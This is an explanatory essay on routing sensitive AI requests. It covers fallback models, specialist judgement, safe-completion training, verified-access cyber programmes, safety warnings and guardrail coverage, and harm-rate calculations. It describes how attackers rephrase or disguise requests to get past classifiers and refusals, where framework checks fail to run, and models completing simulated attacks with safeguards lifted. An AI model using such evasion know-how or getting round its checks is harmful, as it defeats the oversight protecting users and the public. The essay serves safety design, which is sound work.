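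Anthropic's results show how quickly a second-tier model can catch up. On CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, Anthropic reports 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the previous version of its restricted model. Opus 5.5 also led by 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of rediscovering software flaws. An operator that always fell back to its second-best model, in this case Opus 5.5, would be sending attackers to a model that outscored the previous restricted model on both tests.

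Anthropic avoided this by choosing each destination separately. It gave Opus 5.5 its own fallbacks, and it kept Opus 4.8 as the destination for cybersecurity requests while its top public model changed from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. For biology requests, it moved the destination up from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 within two months. Anthropic says it trusts Opus 5 with these requests because the model is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries.

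False positives do more harm the longer an old model stays the destination. A security engineer whose legitimate request sets off a classifier on Fable 5.2 gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already the weaker model in June. Each new Fable widens the gap between the answer she wanted and the one she receives. The operator also has to keep the old model running, or find another one that is weak enough in the right field.

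A reassessment can also show that a request no longer needs a fallback. Anthropic's draft rules are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't. Once many of those models can find a kind of flaw, the company considers it better to let Fable find and fix it too.

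## The case for leaving the decision to the specialists

Both of these detours take the decision away from the model that would normally answer. Alternatively, the router could just match each request with a subject and let the specialist decide how much to answer. In the four-specialist service, the painkiller question would always go to the medical specialist and the login request to the security specialist, whoever sent them.

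### Why the specialist might decide better

The most obvious reason is the specialists' knowledge of their fields. A medical model should recognise how a nurse asks about doses, and which details would be odd in a clinical question. A security model can distinguish a request to prove that a flaw exists from a request to empty a customer database, even if both contain the word "exploit". A small safety classifier has less of this knowledge. But a specialist that is only the general model with different instructions has no extra knowledge. Tests have to show how much better real specialists judge.

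The specialist may also see more of the context. If the service forwards the whole conversation, the medical specialist can connect the question about doses with what the user wrote twenty minutes earlier. Before answering, a specialist can also ask whether the user is safe, or whether the website with the flaw is theirs. This advantage depends on how the operator builds the service. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the main model reads, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is building signals of trust about the account into its safeguards. Such a check could use more information about the user than the specialist has.

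A specialist can also answer part of a request, while a router can only choose which model answers or stop the request. The medical specialist can explain that an overdose may do serious damage before the person feels ill and say where to get urgent help, but leave out the amounts. The security specialist can explain how the login flaw arises and how to repair it without supplying a working attack.

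Finally, the specialists have to handle sensitive requests safely anyway, because the router will miss some of them. A person in despair may mention it only indirectly, and an attacker may present a break-in as homework, so either message can reach a specialist without a flag. An operator that has prepared its specialists for such messages may have little need for special handling at the router.

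### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI has developed a training method that suits this position well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company stopped training its models simply to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request. The new method, called safe completion, trains them according to whether their answers are safe.

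In the paper's example of the problem, two questions about igniting a firework composition from a distance ask for the same electrical figures. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained in the old way, gave the figures when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. An attacker could therefore get the figures just by rephrasing the question. GPT-5, trained in the new way, withheld the figures even for the engineering version. It pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

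The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request and OpenAI's written safety policy for that kind of content. It answers fully if the request is harmless, gives general guidance without operational detail if the content is restricted, or declines with a reason and some alternatives if it can't safely help even in part. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that it learns to recall the rules for itself.

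The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those with a high score. The score is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Safety falls gradually with the severity of a violation. Suppose the security specialist could answer the login request in three ways. A working attack might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the flaw with advice on repairing it might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour the explanation, and because it multiplies the two scores, extra helpfulness can never rescue a plainly unsafe answer.

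OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to fit the method. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. The user's intent still matters if it is explicit. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses even questions it would otherwise be allowed to answer.

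Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so a second comparison, between two smaller models that differed only in their safety method, is more informative. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, except for malicious requests about illegal activity, where it was slightly less safe.

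The new model's safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful than those of its refusal-trained counterpart, by over one point on a 1-to-4 scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. The ratings of human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% for its counterpart, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

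GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also milder. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The severity of failures matters a great deal to an operator that leaves the decision to specialists, because there may be no second check before the answer reaches the user.

OpenAI used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists the method among improvements for people in distress, who might get a partial or general answer instead of unsafe detail. The default GPT-5.5 gave the same kind of answer when it offered defensive help instead of an exploit. Other researchers have taken a more conservative approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses,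 but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

Safe-completion training is the best argument for leaving the decision to the specialists. A router has to judge a dual-use request before any answer exists, while the model that writes the answer can decide detail by detail what to include. An operator could have the router send all dual-use requests to one model with this training, but that model would then be making the decision, and the operator might as well train the usual specialist the same way. A classifier that reads answers also acts after the router, but it can only block a bad answer, not write a better one.

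A partial answer can still fail to give a legitimate user what they need. To get the repair scheduled, the site owner's security team needs proof that the flaw can be exploited, not just an explanation of how such flaws arise. If the specialist can't tell the team from a stranger, it has to either give both of them the proof or withhold it from both.

### Specialists for approved users

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals had been getting frequent refusals from the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by checking who the user is. Under their access programmes, an approved professional can do the opposite of falling back, and take a sensitive request to a model with fewer restrictions and sometimes more expertise.

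OpenAI calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak. Anthropic enlarged its own in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies it on the ground that the public models block most cybersecurity work to limit misuse, while defenders need the strongest tools. Both programmes have tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking repairs | Individuals and organisations |
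| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

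The companies lift the restrictions in different places. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them. Removing the filters around Sol, as Daybreak Blue does, raised the figure only to 2.0%, so Sol's training alone was enough to stop nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

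Anthropic relies more on the classifiers around the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage attacks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and Opus 5.5 completed 34. That 68% success rate is almost identical to the one Anthropic reported for the model without safeguards, so the model's own judgement seems to have prevented very few attacks. The approval and the settings that came with it mostly determined what was allowed, which makes Anthropic's programme a weaker example of specialist judgement than it first appears.

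The "specialist" in such a programme may also be only slightly more expert. For the site owner's team, the main difference between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol is that the cyber model will do the job. The cyber model did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding unknown ones. But Sol did better on a harder exploitation test with the standard limit on steps, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

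Biology has similar programmes. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, most researchers in biology and chemistry are limited to the Opus models, but Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets verified organisations use the stronger Mythos models for internal research. Other researchers may be missing results like those reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% typically in the field. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes another programme, which asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show that the research fits their institution's mission.

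### What approval can and can't settle

Approval can establish that a user belongs to the site owner's team, which the text of a request can't, because only the real team can prove its identity. Supporters of routing by subject alone can accept this check because it applies to the user and leaves the request to the specialist.

The checks are demanding. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and give evidence of the team's skill. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key, which is sensible because a stolen account would be valuable to an attacker. It also asks for more as its models get stronger.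 Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval to get the same on Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

Verifying who someone is doesn't establish what they are doing, since an approved tester could still target somebody else's website. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and any request with stated malicious intent, and keeps data to watch for misuse. OpenAI advises developers whose AI agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the approved scope and have a person review the doubtful ones. The model can also judge some requests itself, as GPT-5.5 did when it declined to attack a live target for a verified defender.

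In biology, even a genuine affiliation can be a poor guide. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user at a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user disguised their location to reach less restricted models. Anthropic found several cases involving scientists or state-backed groups, and limited suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. A programme that checked only for a real institution and a scientific purpose might have admitted some of these people.

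The programmes are also of little use to a service that is open to the public. OpenAI forbids approved customers from using Daybreak in anything they offer to their own customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside product, and in late 2026 it did not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. The four-specialist service could therefore offer such a model to the operator's own security team but not to its users. The operator's router would also need a rule that applies only to approved staff, because developers have to name the cyber model and the access tier in requests to OpenAI's API.

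### Requests that arrive from another model

In many services the component that hands over a request is itself a language model, so the specialist needs a rule for how far to trust it. In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, that trust depends on role. An AI that gives Claude instructions counts as an operator or a user, just as a person in the same position would. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it is their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information, not instructions.

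Suppose a general model passes on the login request with a note that the site's owner has approved the test. Under the constitution, if the general model has no authority to approve the test itself, the specialist should treat the note as a report that approval was given, not as the approval itself. The decision stays with the specialist, as this position requires.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave tool outputs no authority by default. If a service connects its specialists as tools, the general model should therefore use a medical specialist's answer as evidence and ignore any instructions in it.

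One passage in Anthropic's constitution fits less well with subject-only routing. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it isn't the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the operators have others. That is a reasonable way to reduce excessive caution, but an operator that removes the safety check from its router removes one of the safeguards the specialist may rely on.

### If one specialist is unsafe

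The main objection is that this position works only if every specialist is well aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as its operator and the public would want. A service with good medical, security and general specialists can still have a poorly aligned legal one. Since the router routes by subject alone, an attacker can present the login request as a legal question about what counts as proof of a break-in, and reach the model most likely to reveal too much. The operator also has to test every specialist it adds.

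Specialists are also hard to keep safe. GPT-5.6-Cyber is useful to defenders because it rarely refuses, so its own judgement would offer little protection if the wrong person gained access. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment. In August 2025 it also admitted that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. A model that correctly suggested a crisis line at the first mention of suicide might, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. The medical specialist that reads the last twenty minutes of a conversation therefore has more evidence, but may also be less reliable by then.

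People who favour specialist judgement can reply that special routing also needs well-aligned specialists, because the requests a router misses go to the same careless legal model. They are right, but a router that catches most dangerous requests still reduces how many reach that model, which may help an operator that can't repair it this month.

A better reply is that an operator doesn't have to align each specialist from scratch. If the four specialists are one well-trained model with four sets of instructions, they share its safety training, but also its weaknesses. If a specialist has to be permissive to be useful, the operator can restrict it to approved users, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6-Cyber. That leaves specialists that the operator has trained separately and opened to everyone. The operator has to do the safety training and testing for those itself, and until it does, it has little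 reason to trust their judgement on a sensitive request.

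## The case for passing the request on with a warning

An operator that doesn't fully trust its specialists can still let them decide how to answer sensitive requests. The router checks the request for signs of danger and sends it to the usual specialist with a note of what it found. The specialist then doesn't have to detect every sign of danger itself, and the note can include information from earlier conversations that the specialist never receives.

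### What a useful warning contains

Suppose a user writes about wanting to die and, twenty minutes later, asks what dose of painkiller is dangerous. If a classifier only labels the second message "unsafe", the medical specialist can't tell from the label whether the danger is suicide, a plan to poison someone else or a jailbreak, and each calls for a different reply. A useful warning would state the danger, the classifier's confidence and where the evidence is, for example: "Possible suicide risk, confidence 0.8. Twenty minutes ago the user wrote of wanting to die, and has not mentioned it since." The specialist can then read the earlier message and disregard the warning if the user was only quoting a song.

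Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a system that passes requests on with a warning, described in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. Their model GuardAdvisor labels each request harmless or harmful and briefly explains why. If it identifies a concern, the system puts the explanation before the user's message, and the usual model answers under its usual rules. The label has only two values because real requests often mix several risks, and the explanation can describe them together. This step adds about 2 to 10% to the response time.

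GuardAdvisor correctly judged 86% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier that gives only a label, correctly judged 96% of the harmful requests but only 57% of the harmless ones. GuardAdvisor's explanations also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, which won 63% of comparisons on requests with typing errors and similar noise, and 69% on requests that tested its honesty about its own limits. But those requests were all harmless, so the comparisons don't show how much a warning reduces harm.

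Research on agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or databases, gives more direct evidence. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a second model checks each action before the agent carries it out, and reports whether the user's request is harmful and whether the action stems from an attack, such as instructions hidden in a web page. The agent then uses the report to reconsider the action. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. Stopping the whole job at the first suspicion would have left some of those tasks unfinished.

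An explanation also helps when an action is blocked. *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that agents corrected a forbidden action more often when told which rule it broke than when simply denied. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a prompt that leaves the agent to weigh the feedback against what the user originally wanted, and tells it that the feedback doesn't specify how severe the problem is. The agent could weigh the feedback more easily if it included a stated confidence.

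### OpenAI's safety summaries

If the user wrote yesterday, in a separate conversation, that they wanted to die, the medical specialist wouldn't know even if the service forwarded all of today's messages. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to deal with this problem. These are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them "only for a limited time", but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take it into account.

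OpenAI tested the change on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in cases where the danger emerged across several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI built these internal tests from hard cases, so the gains in ordinary use are probably smaller. The company also gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 39% could be a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 83%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer. Because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully at the same time, the figures don't isolate the effect of the notes.

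The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI has suggested that similar methods might help with biology and cybersecurity. An attacker in those areas may split a campaign into small steps that each look innocent, and a note could connect them.

### Asking a person first

The security specialist can't tell from a warning whether the login request comes from the site's owner or a stranger. One solution is to let the system ask a person. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses to execute it, ask a person or refuse. It should ask if, for example, an important detail is missing, the action is irreversible, or the approval came second-hand. A general model's note that the site's owner has approved the login test would be second-hand approval. When Safety Sentry asks, it gives a reason and a question,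 so the person doesn't have to work out what went wrong from the whole record.

On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry chose correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best general model, Claude Opus 4.7. It asked unnecessarily on 5.05% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the general models had only a prompt. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training, its lead shrank to 4.6 points (85.4% against 80.8%), and it asked unnecessarily on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

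The operator can adjust how often the model asks. Safety Sentry gives each of the three choices a probability, and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action only if q reaches a threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, which makes q 0.625. The threshold that best balanced the two errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system. Safety Sentry would therefore ask first in the password manager and go ahead in the support system.

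Asking works only if the right person answers. A stranger who wants to break into the website will say that it is theirs, so the question has to go to the owner or to a reviewer who can check. The reviewer also needs the evidence. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent whose action fails a check gets feedback and a limited number of new attempts. If they all fail, the system blocks the action and sends a person the complete history, including the feedback. Asking the user in distress "Are you safe right now?" can be part of a good answer, though the medical specialist can't count on an honest reply.

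### Checking the answer too

Even a specialist trained to give safe completions can answer badly after a good warning. A second check can review the answer together with the original warning. If the medical specialist lists dangerous doses for a user at risk of suicide, the check can block the answer or return it for revision. The same list might be fine for a nurse, so a check without the warning could easily get one of the two cases wrong.

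Operators of agents often place their checks on tool calls, which can do immediate damage. But a medical specialist model may never call a tool, and *LEANGUARD* acknowledges that checks on tool calls miss any harm in the text of an answer.

### Which agents the checks cover

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building services that route between agents, some safety checks don't apply after a general agent hands a conversation to a medical one. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. So if the general agent receives the user's message first and the medical agent writes the answer, the medical agent's input checks and the general agent's output checks don't run. OpenAI explains that it intended input checks for the user's own input. Tool checks apply only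 to the tools they are attached to, but a pause for human approval still works after a hand-over.

Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer attach a check, called a callback, to a single agent. The kit's *Plugins* describes a broader option, in which the developer registers a plugin once and it applies to every agent, model call and tool in the application. Google recommends plugins for safety rules. Plugins can also add text to a model's prompt, so the same plugin could detect a danger and add a warning to the specialist's prompt.

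Microsoft's Foundry platform can check an agent's user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. An agent without its own set of checks inherits those of its underlying model, but a custom set replaces all of the model's checks, so anything the developer leaves out goes unchecked. Foundry can flag content without blocking it for models, but its checks for agents, which are still in preview, can't flag content without also blocking it. An operator that wants an agent to receive a warning instead has to build that feature itself.

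Amazon's Bedrock Agents gives each agent in a team, including the supervisor that routes requests, its own checks, according to AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*. Amazon has closed that product to new customers. Microsoft has proposed the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that any framework can adopt, with checkpoints for input, the model, stored state, tools and output.

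### When the warning is wrong

A warning might make a sound specialist's answer worse. In the GuardAdvisor study, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o advise GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, but it had no special training for giving this advice. On requests with typing errors, GPT-4o-mini's answers with the advice lost to its unaided answers in 59% of comparisons and won in 39%.

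Agents can also leave good advice unused. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents consult a model that predicted the consequences of their actions. On simulated digital work, two of the four agents followed safety rules slightly better when they could consult the model, and two slightly worse. When a predicted danger blocked the action until the agent revised it, all four improved, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, though three completed less of their work. The agents consulted the model in fewer than half of their runs, so the weak result for optional advice doesn't apply directly to a router's warning, which the specialist receives without asking.

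Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions in the blocking version for one of the agents. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text cut its task completion by about 10 points. Reversing the predictions left completion at 13.7 out of 100, but this also made the system block harmless actions, so the result is weak evidence of how far a false warning alone would mislead an agent. In some other runs, agents took a prediction of no risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks. A router should therefore send no warning when it finds no risk, rather than tell the specialist that the request is safe.

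Wrongly flagging a harmless request usually does less damage if the router passes it on with a warning than if it blocks it. On the day the four-specialist service flags 150 of its 10,000 requests, 70 of them wrongly, blocking would leave 70 harmless users without an answer. If the specialists correctly disregard 50 of those 70 warnings, only 20 users get an unnecessarily guarded reply. But the specialists may also disregard some of the 80 correct warnings, and each mistake could let through an answer that a block would have stopped. An operator can reduce this risk by blocking the most dangerous requests and passing on the rest of the flagged requests with warnings.

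Results from a coding agent suggest that the gains can outweigh the losses. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to the agent, and reviewers counted 129 runs with safety gains and 32 with adverse effects. In 55 runs the agent left some harmless work undone. An operator can check for the same problem before launch by giving its specialists deliberately wrong warnings and measuring how often they follow them. It should also test whether each specialist still looks for danger itself, since models that work in teams sometimes leave the checking to one another.

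### Keeping notes on distress

Warnings that carry over between conversations require the service to store notes about some of the most private things people write. Users who know this may say less, even when they need help. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that people may review ChatGPT conversations that contain threats of serious harm to others, and that OpenAI may refer extreme cases to the police. OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries doesn't mention such referrals, or explain whether users can read, correct or delete the notes kept about them.

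Mistakes in a note can also last longer than mistakes in a single answer. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, so some contained errors, and even an accurate note can go out of date. Safety Sentry can use notes about a user's preferences. When Chen and colleagues made those notes contradictory or outdated in a test of 100 cases, its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

OpenAI's summaries are narrow in scope, which addresses part of the privacy objection. The company doesn't use them for general personalisation and keeps them only for a limited time, which reduces the harm from an old or mistaken note. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, so the notes didn't noticeably intrude on ordinary conversations. A short note also reveals less to the medical specialist than yesterday's full conversation would. An operator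 that finds even this too intrusive can limit its warnings to the current conversation, which would still cover the painkiller question if the user asked it twenty minutes later, but not the next day.

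## Does special routing only move the weakness to the next model?

Critics of special routing have one general objection, which applies to people in distress and to attackers alike. Whatever destination the operator chooses, a language model usually writes the answer in the end, and every language model makes mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. The router makes errors, so some sensitive requests reach their usual specialist anyway.
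2. Another model answers the requests that the router diverts, and that model can fail too.
3. A harmful answer is therefore possible on either path, and the operator has gained nothing but an extra step.

Suppose a stranger asks the four-specialist service to show that a website's login page can be exploited. The security specialist may write the attack if the classifier misses the request, and the fallback model may write it even if the classifier catches the request. A critic would conclude that the operator should have made the security specialist safer and left the router alone.

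Detection misses some dangerous requests, and the model that receives a sensitive request can still answer it badly. OpenAI reports that the monitor for dangerous GPT-5.3-Codex traffic caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts in a deliberately difficult test. The model that received distressed ChatGPT users from October 2025 still gave unacceptable answers in about 7% of OpenAI's hardest mental-health tests.

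The extra step can add errors of its own, as Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn of fallback mechanisms in *Lost in the Fallback*. They tested four small models that choose one option from a list, as many routers do. Each list had 15 ordinary options and a fallback for everything else. On one set of questions, a model chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the questions' category had its own option. When the researchers moved that category into the fallback, accuracy on the same questions fell to 23.1%, although the model had correctly identified the category of every question in a separate test.

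That was one of the worst results. The best of the four models picked the fallback correctly 74% to 98% of the time, and the questions were ordinary, not harmful. An operator can also avoid part of the problem by having the model name only the category and letting ordinary code look up the destination. For the model with the steep fall, this raised the share of questions it handled correctly in both arrangements from 21.0% to 65.8%. Still, a router's recall has to be measured by the requests that reach the special destination, because a classifier may recognise more than that.

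### How much the extra step gains

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. Both paths can produce a harmful answer, but the operator needs to know how often each one does.

The formula for distressed messages works for any special destination. With *r* for the router's recall, *s* for the usual specialist's harm rate and *d* for the special destination's, the overall harm rate is

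r × d + (1 − r) × s.

The gain from special routing is

r × (s − d).

Imagine 1,000 harmful requests, a router that catches 90% of them (r = 0.9) and a usual specialist that answers 10% of them harmfully (s = 0.10). Without special routing, 100 requests get a harmful answer. With it, the router moves 900 requests and leaves 100, of which the specialist answers 10 harmfully. The rest depends on the destination:

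- If d = 0.02, the destination adds 18 harmful answers. The total is 28, a harm rate of 0.028.
- If d = 0.10, it adds 90. The total is 100 again, and the operator has gained nothing.
- If d = 0.15, it adds 135. The total is 145, a harm rate of 0.145, and the service has become less safe.

The argument holds only when both models fail equally often. If the destination fails more often than the specialist, the problem is worse than the critic claims, because improving the router increases harm. With d = 0.15, perfect recall would raise the harm rate from 0.145 to 0.15.

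Bhatti and Vaddina derive the same relation for a router that sometimes departs from the best single model. The change in harm equals the share of requests the router moves, multiplied by the difference in harm on those requests. They also estimate the effect of an attack that changed how often a system called its fallback model. The attack raised harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others, so an operator can't use a classifier's accuracy alone to judge whether the whole arrangement is safe.

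So far, all harmful answers have counted equally, however severe. If the destination fails as often as the specialist, on 10% of requests, but is less capable, each of its harmful answers might do only a fifth of the damage. Its 90 harmful answers would then do as much damage as 18 from the specialist. With the 10 from missed requests, the total is again equivalent to 28, or 0.028. The service gives as many harmful answers as before, but they do 72% less damage.

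This calculation requires measuring all harms in the same unit, which isn't possible for some of them. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a way to score whole AI systems that accounts for both the probability and the consequences of failure. If a failure, such as a refund issued in error, has a defensible price, they multiply that price by the failure's probability and subtract the result from the system's value. For a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, they instead set a maximum probability, and no saving elsewhere can make up for exceeding it.

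An operator could set such a limit for answers that give an attacker serious help. If the fallback model is too weak to give serious help, its 90 failures don't count towards the limit. The 10 harmful answers to requests the classifier missed still count, and they amount to 1% of the harmful requests. If the limit were 0.5%, the service would exceed it however weak the fallback model was, and the operator would have to improve the classifier or the specialist.

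The calculations also assume that the missed requests are typical, which is probably too optimistic. A disguise that gets a request past the classifier may also get it past the specialist. If the specialist answers 30% of the missed requests harmfully and *d* is 0.02, then 1,000 requests produce 18 harmful answers from those the router caught and 30 from those it missed, a harm rate of 0.048. More than 60% of the harmful answers come from the tenth of requests that the router missed.

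Special routing also helps less when the requests the router misses are harder than typical ones. If the specialist's average over all 1,000 requests is still 10%, it would answer only about 7.8% of the caught requests harmfully without special routing. The gain from special routing is then 5.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 when the misses are typical. An operator that multiplies its overall recall by the overall difference between two models will overestimate the benefit.

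The argument therefore holds unless the next model differs from the usual specialist in a way relevant to harm. For example, it might have better judgement, less dangerous capabilities or more knowledge of the user, or be monitored more closely.

### Where the next model differs

For people in distress, the model they are routed to has to have better judgement than the default. On OpenAI's difficult mental-health test, the default model of August 2025 gave unacceptable answers 72.7% of the time, and its October replacement did so 7.4% of the time. Had OpenAI kept the August model as the default and used a router with 90% recall to send distressed users to the October one, the rate on this test would have been 13.9%, and more than half of those failures would have come from users the router missed.

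That is a large gain, and the critic's argument clearly fails here. But OpenAI made the October model the default, which brings the rate down to 7.4% without a router. The critic is right about the remedy in this case, but for a different reason: a better default model also answers the messages a router would miss. An operator still needs the router only if it can't use the better model everywhere.

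The difference in judgement can also shrink or reverse with the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that November's Instant model did slightly worse than October's on the difficult tests for mental health and emotional reliance. By that measure, an operator that always sent distressed users to its newest model would have moved them to a slightly worse one.

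A new model can look better or worse than its predecessor depending on the test. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult emotional-reliance test, but early measurements in real traffic showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. The difficult tests are close to a worst case, because they consist mostly of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. OpenAI planned to keep measuring real traffic after the launch, and mentioned routing to specific safer models as a further step if the results showed a need for it. Measuring first is sensible, because an operator can't otherwise know whether routing helps.

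It also has to measure the difference for each kind of request. The October 2025 model improved on its August predecessor in 12 of the 13 categories that OpenAI reported, but its score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. That fall is too small to matter much, but a larger one would mean that a good model for suicidal users was a poor one for users drawn to political violence.

Whether special routing only moves the weakness depends on how capable the fallback model is at the particular dangerous task. It did only move the weakness for the software flaws at the centre of the dispute in June 2026, because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In that case, only Opus 4.8's own refusals and classifiers could reduce the harm. If the same disguise defeats both models' checks, the two sets together protect much less than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

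Programmes for approved users depend on knowing the user, because a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly every advanced request. If 80 legitimate testers and 20 attackers each ask for a working exploit, an ordinary specialist that answers a tenth of the attackers gives two harmful answers. If the operator instead verifies every user, wrongly approves one attacker, and sends approved users to a model that completes 95% of such requests, that model gives about one harmful answer. The ordinary specialist still gives about two to the 19 attackers who failed the check, which brings the total to about three.

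The harm has risen slightly, from two answers to about three, but roughly 76 of the 80 legitimate testers now get a complete answer. The operator has accepted a little more risk to be much more useful, rather than moving a weakness from one model to another. The check on users keeps that risk small.

A request passed on with a warning still goes to the usual specialist, which now has more information, so no other model is involved. If *w* is the specialist's harm rate when it receives a warning, the overall harm rate falls by r × (s − w). If the specialist ignores the warnings, *w* equals *s* and the critic's argument applies in full. At 90% recall, a warning that cuts the specialist's harm rate from 10% to 5% would bring the overall rate down to 5.5%.

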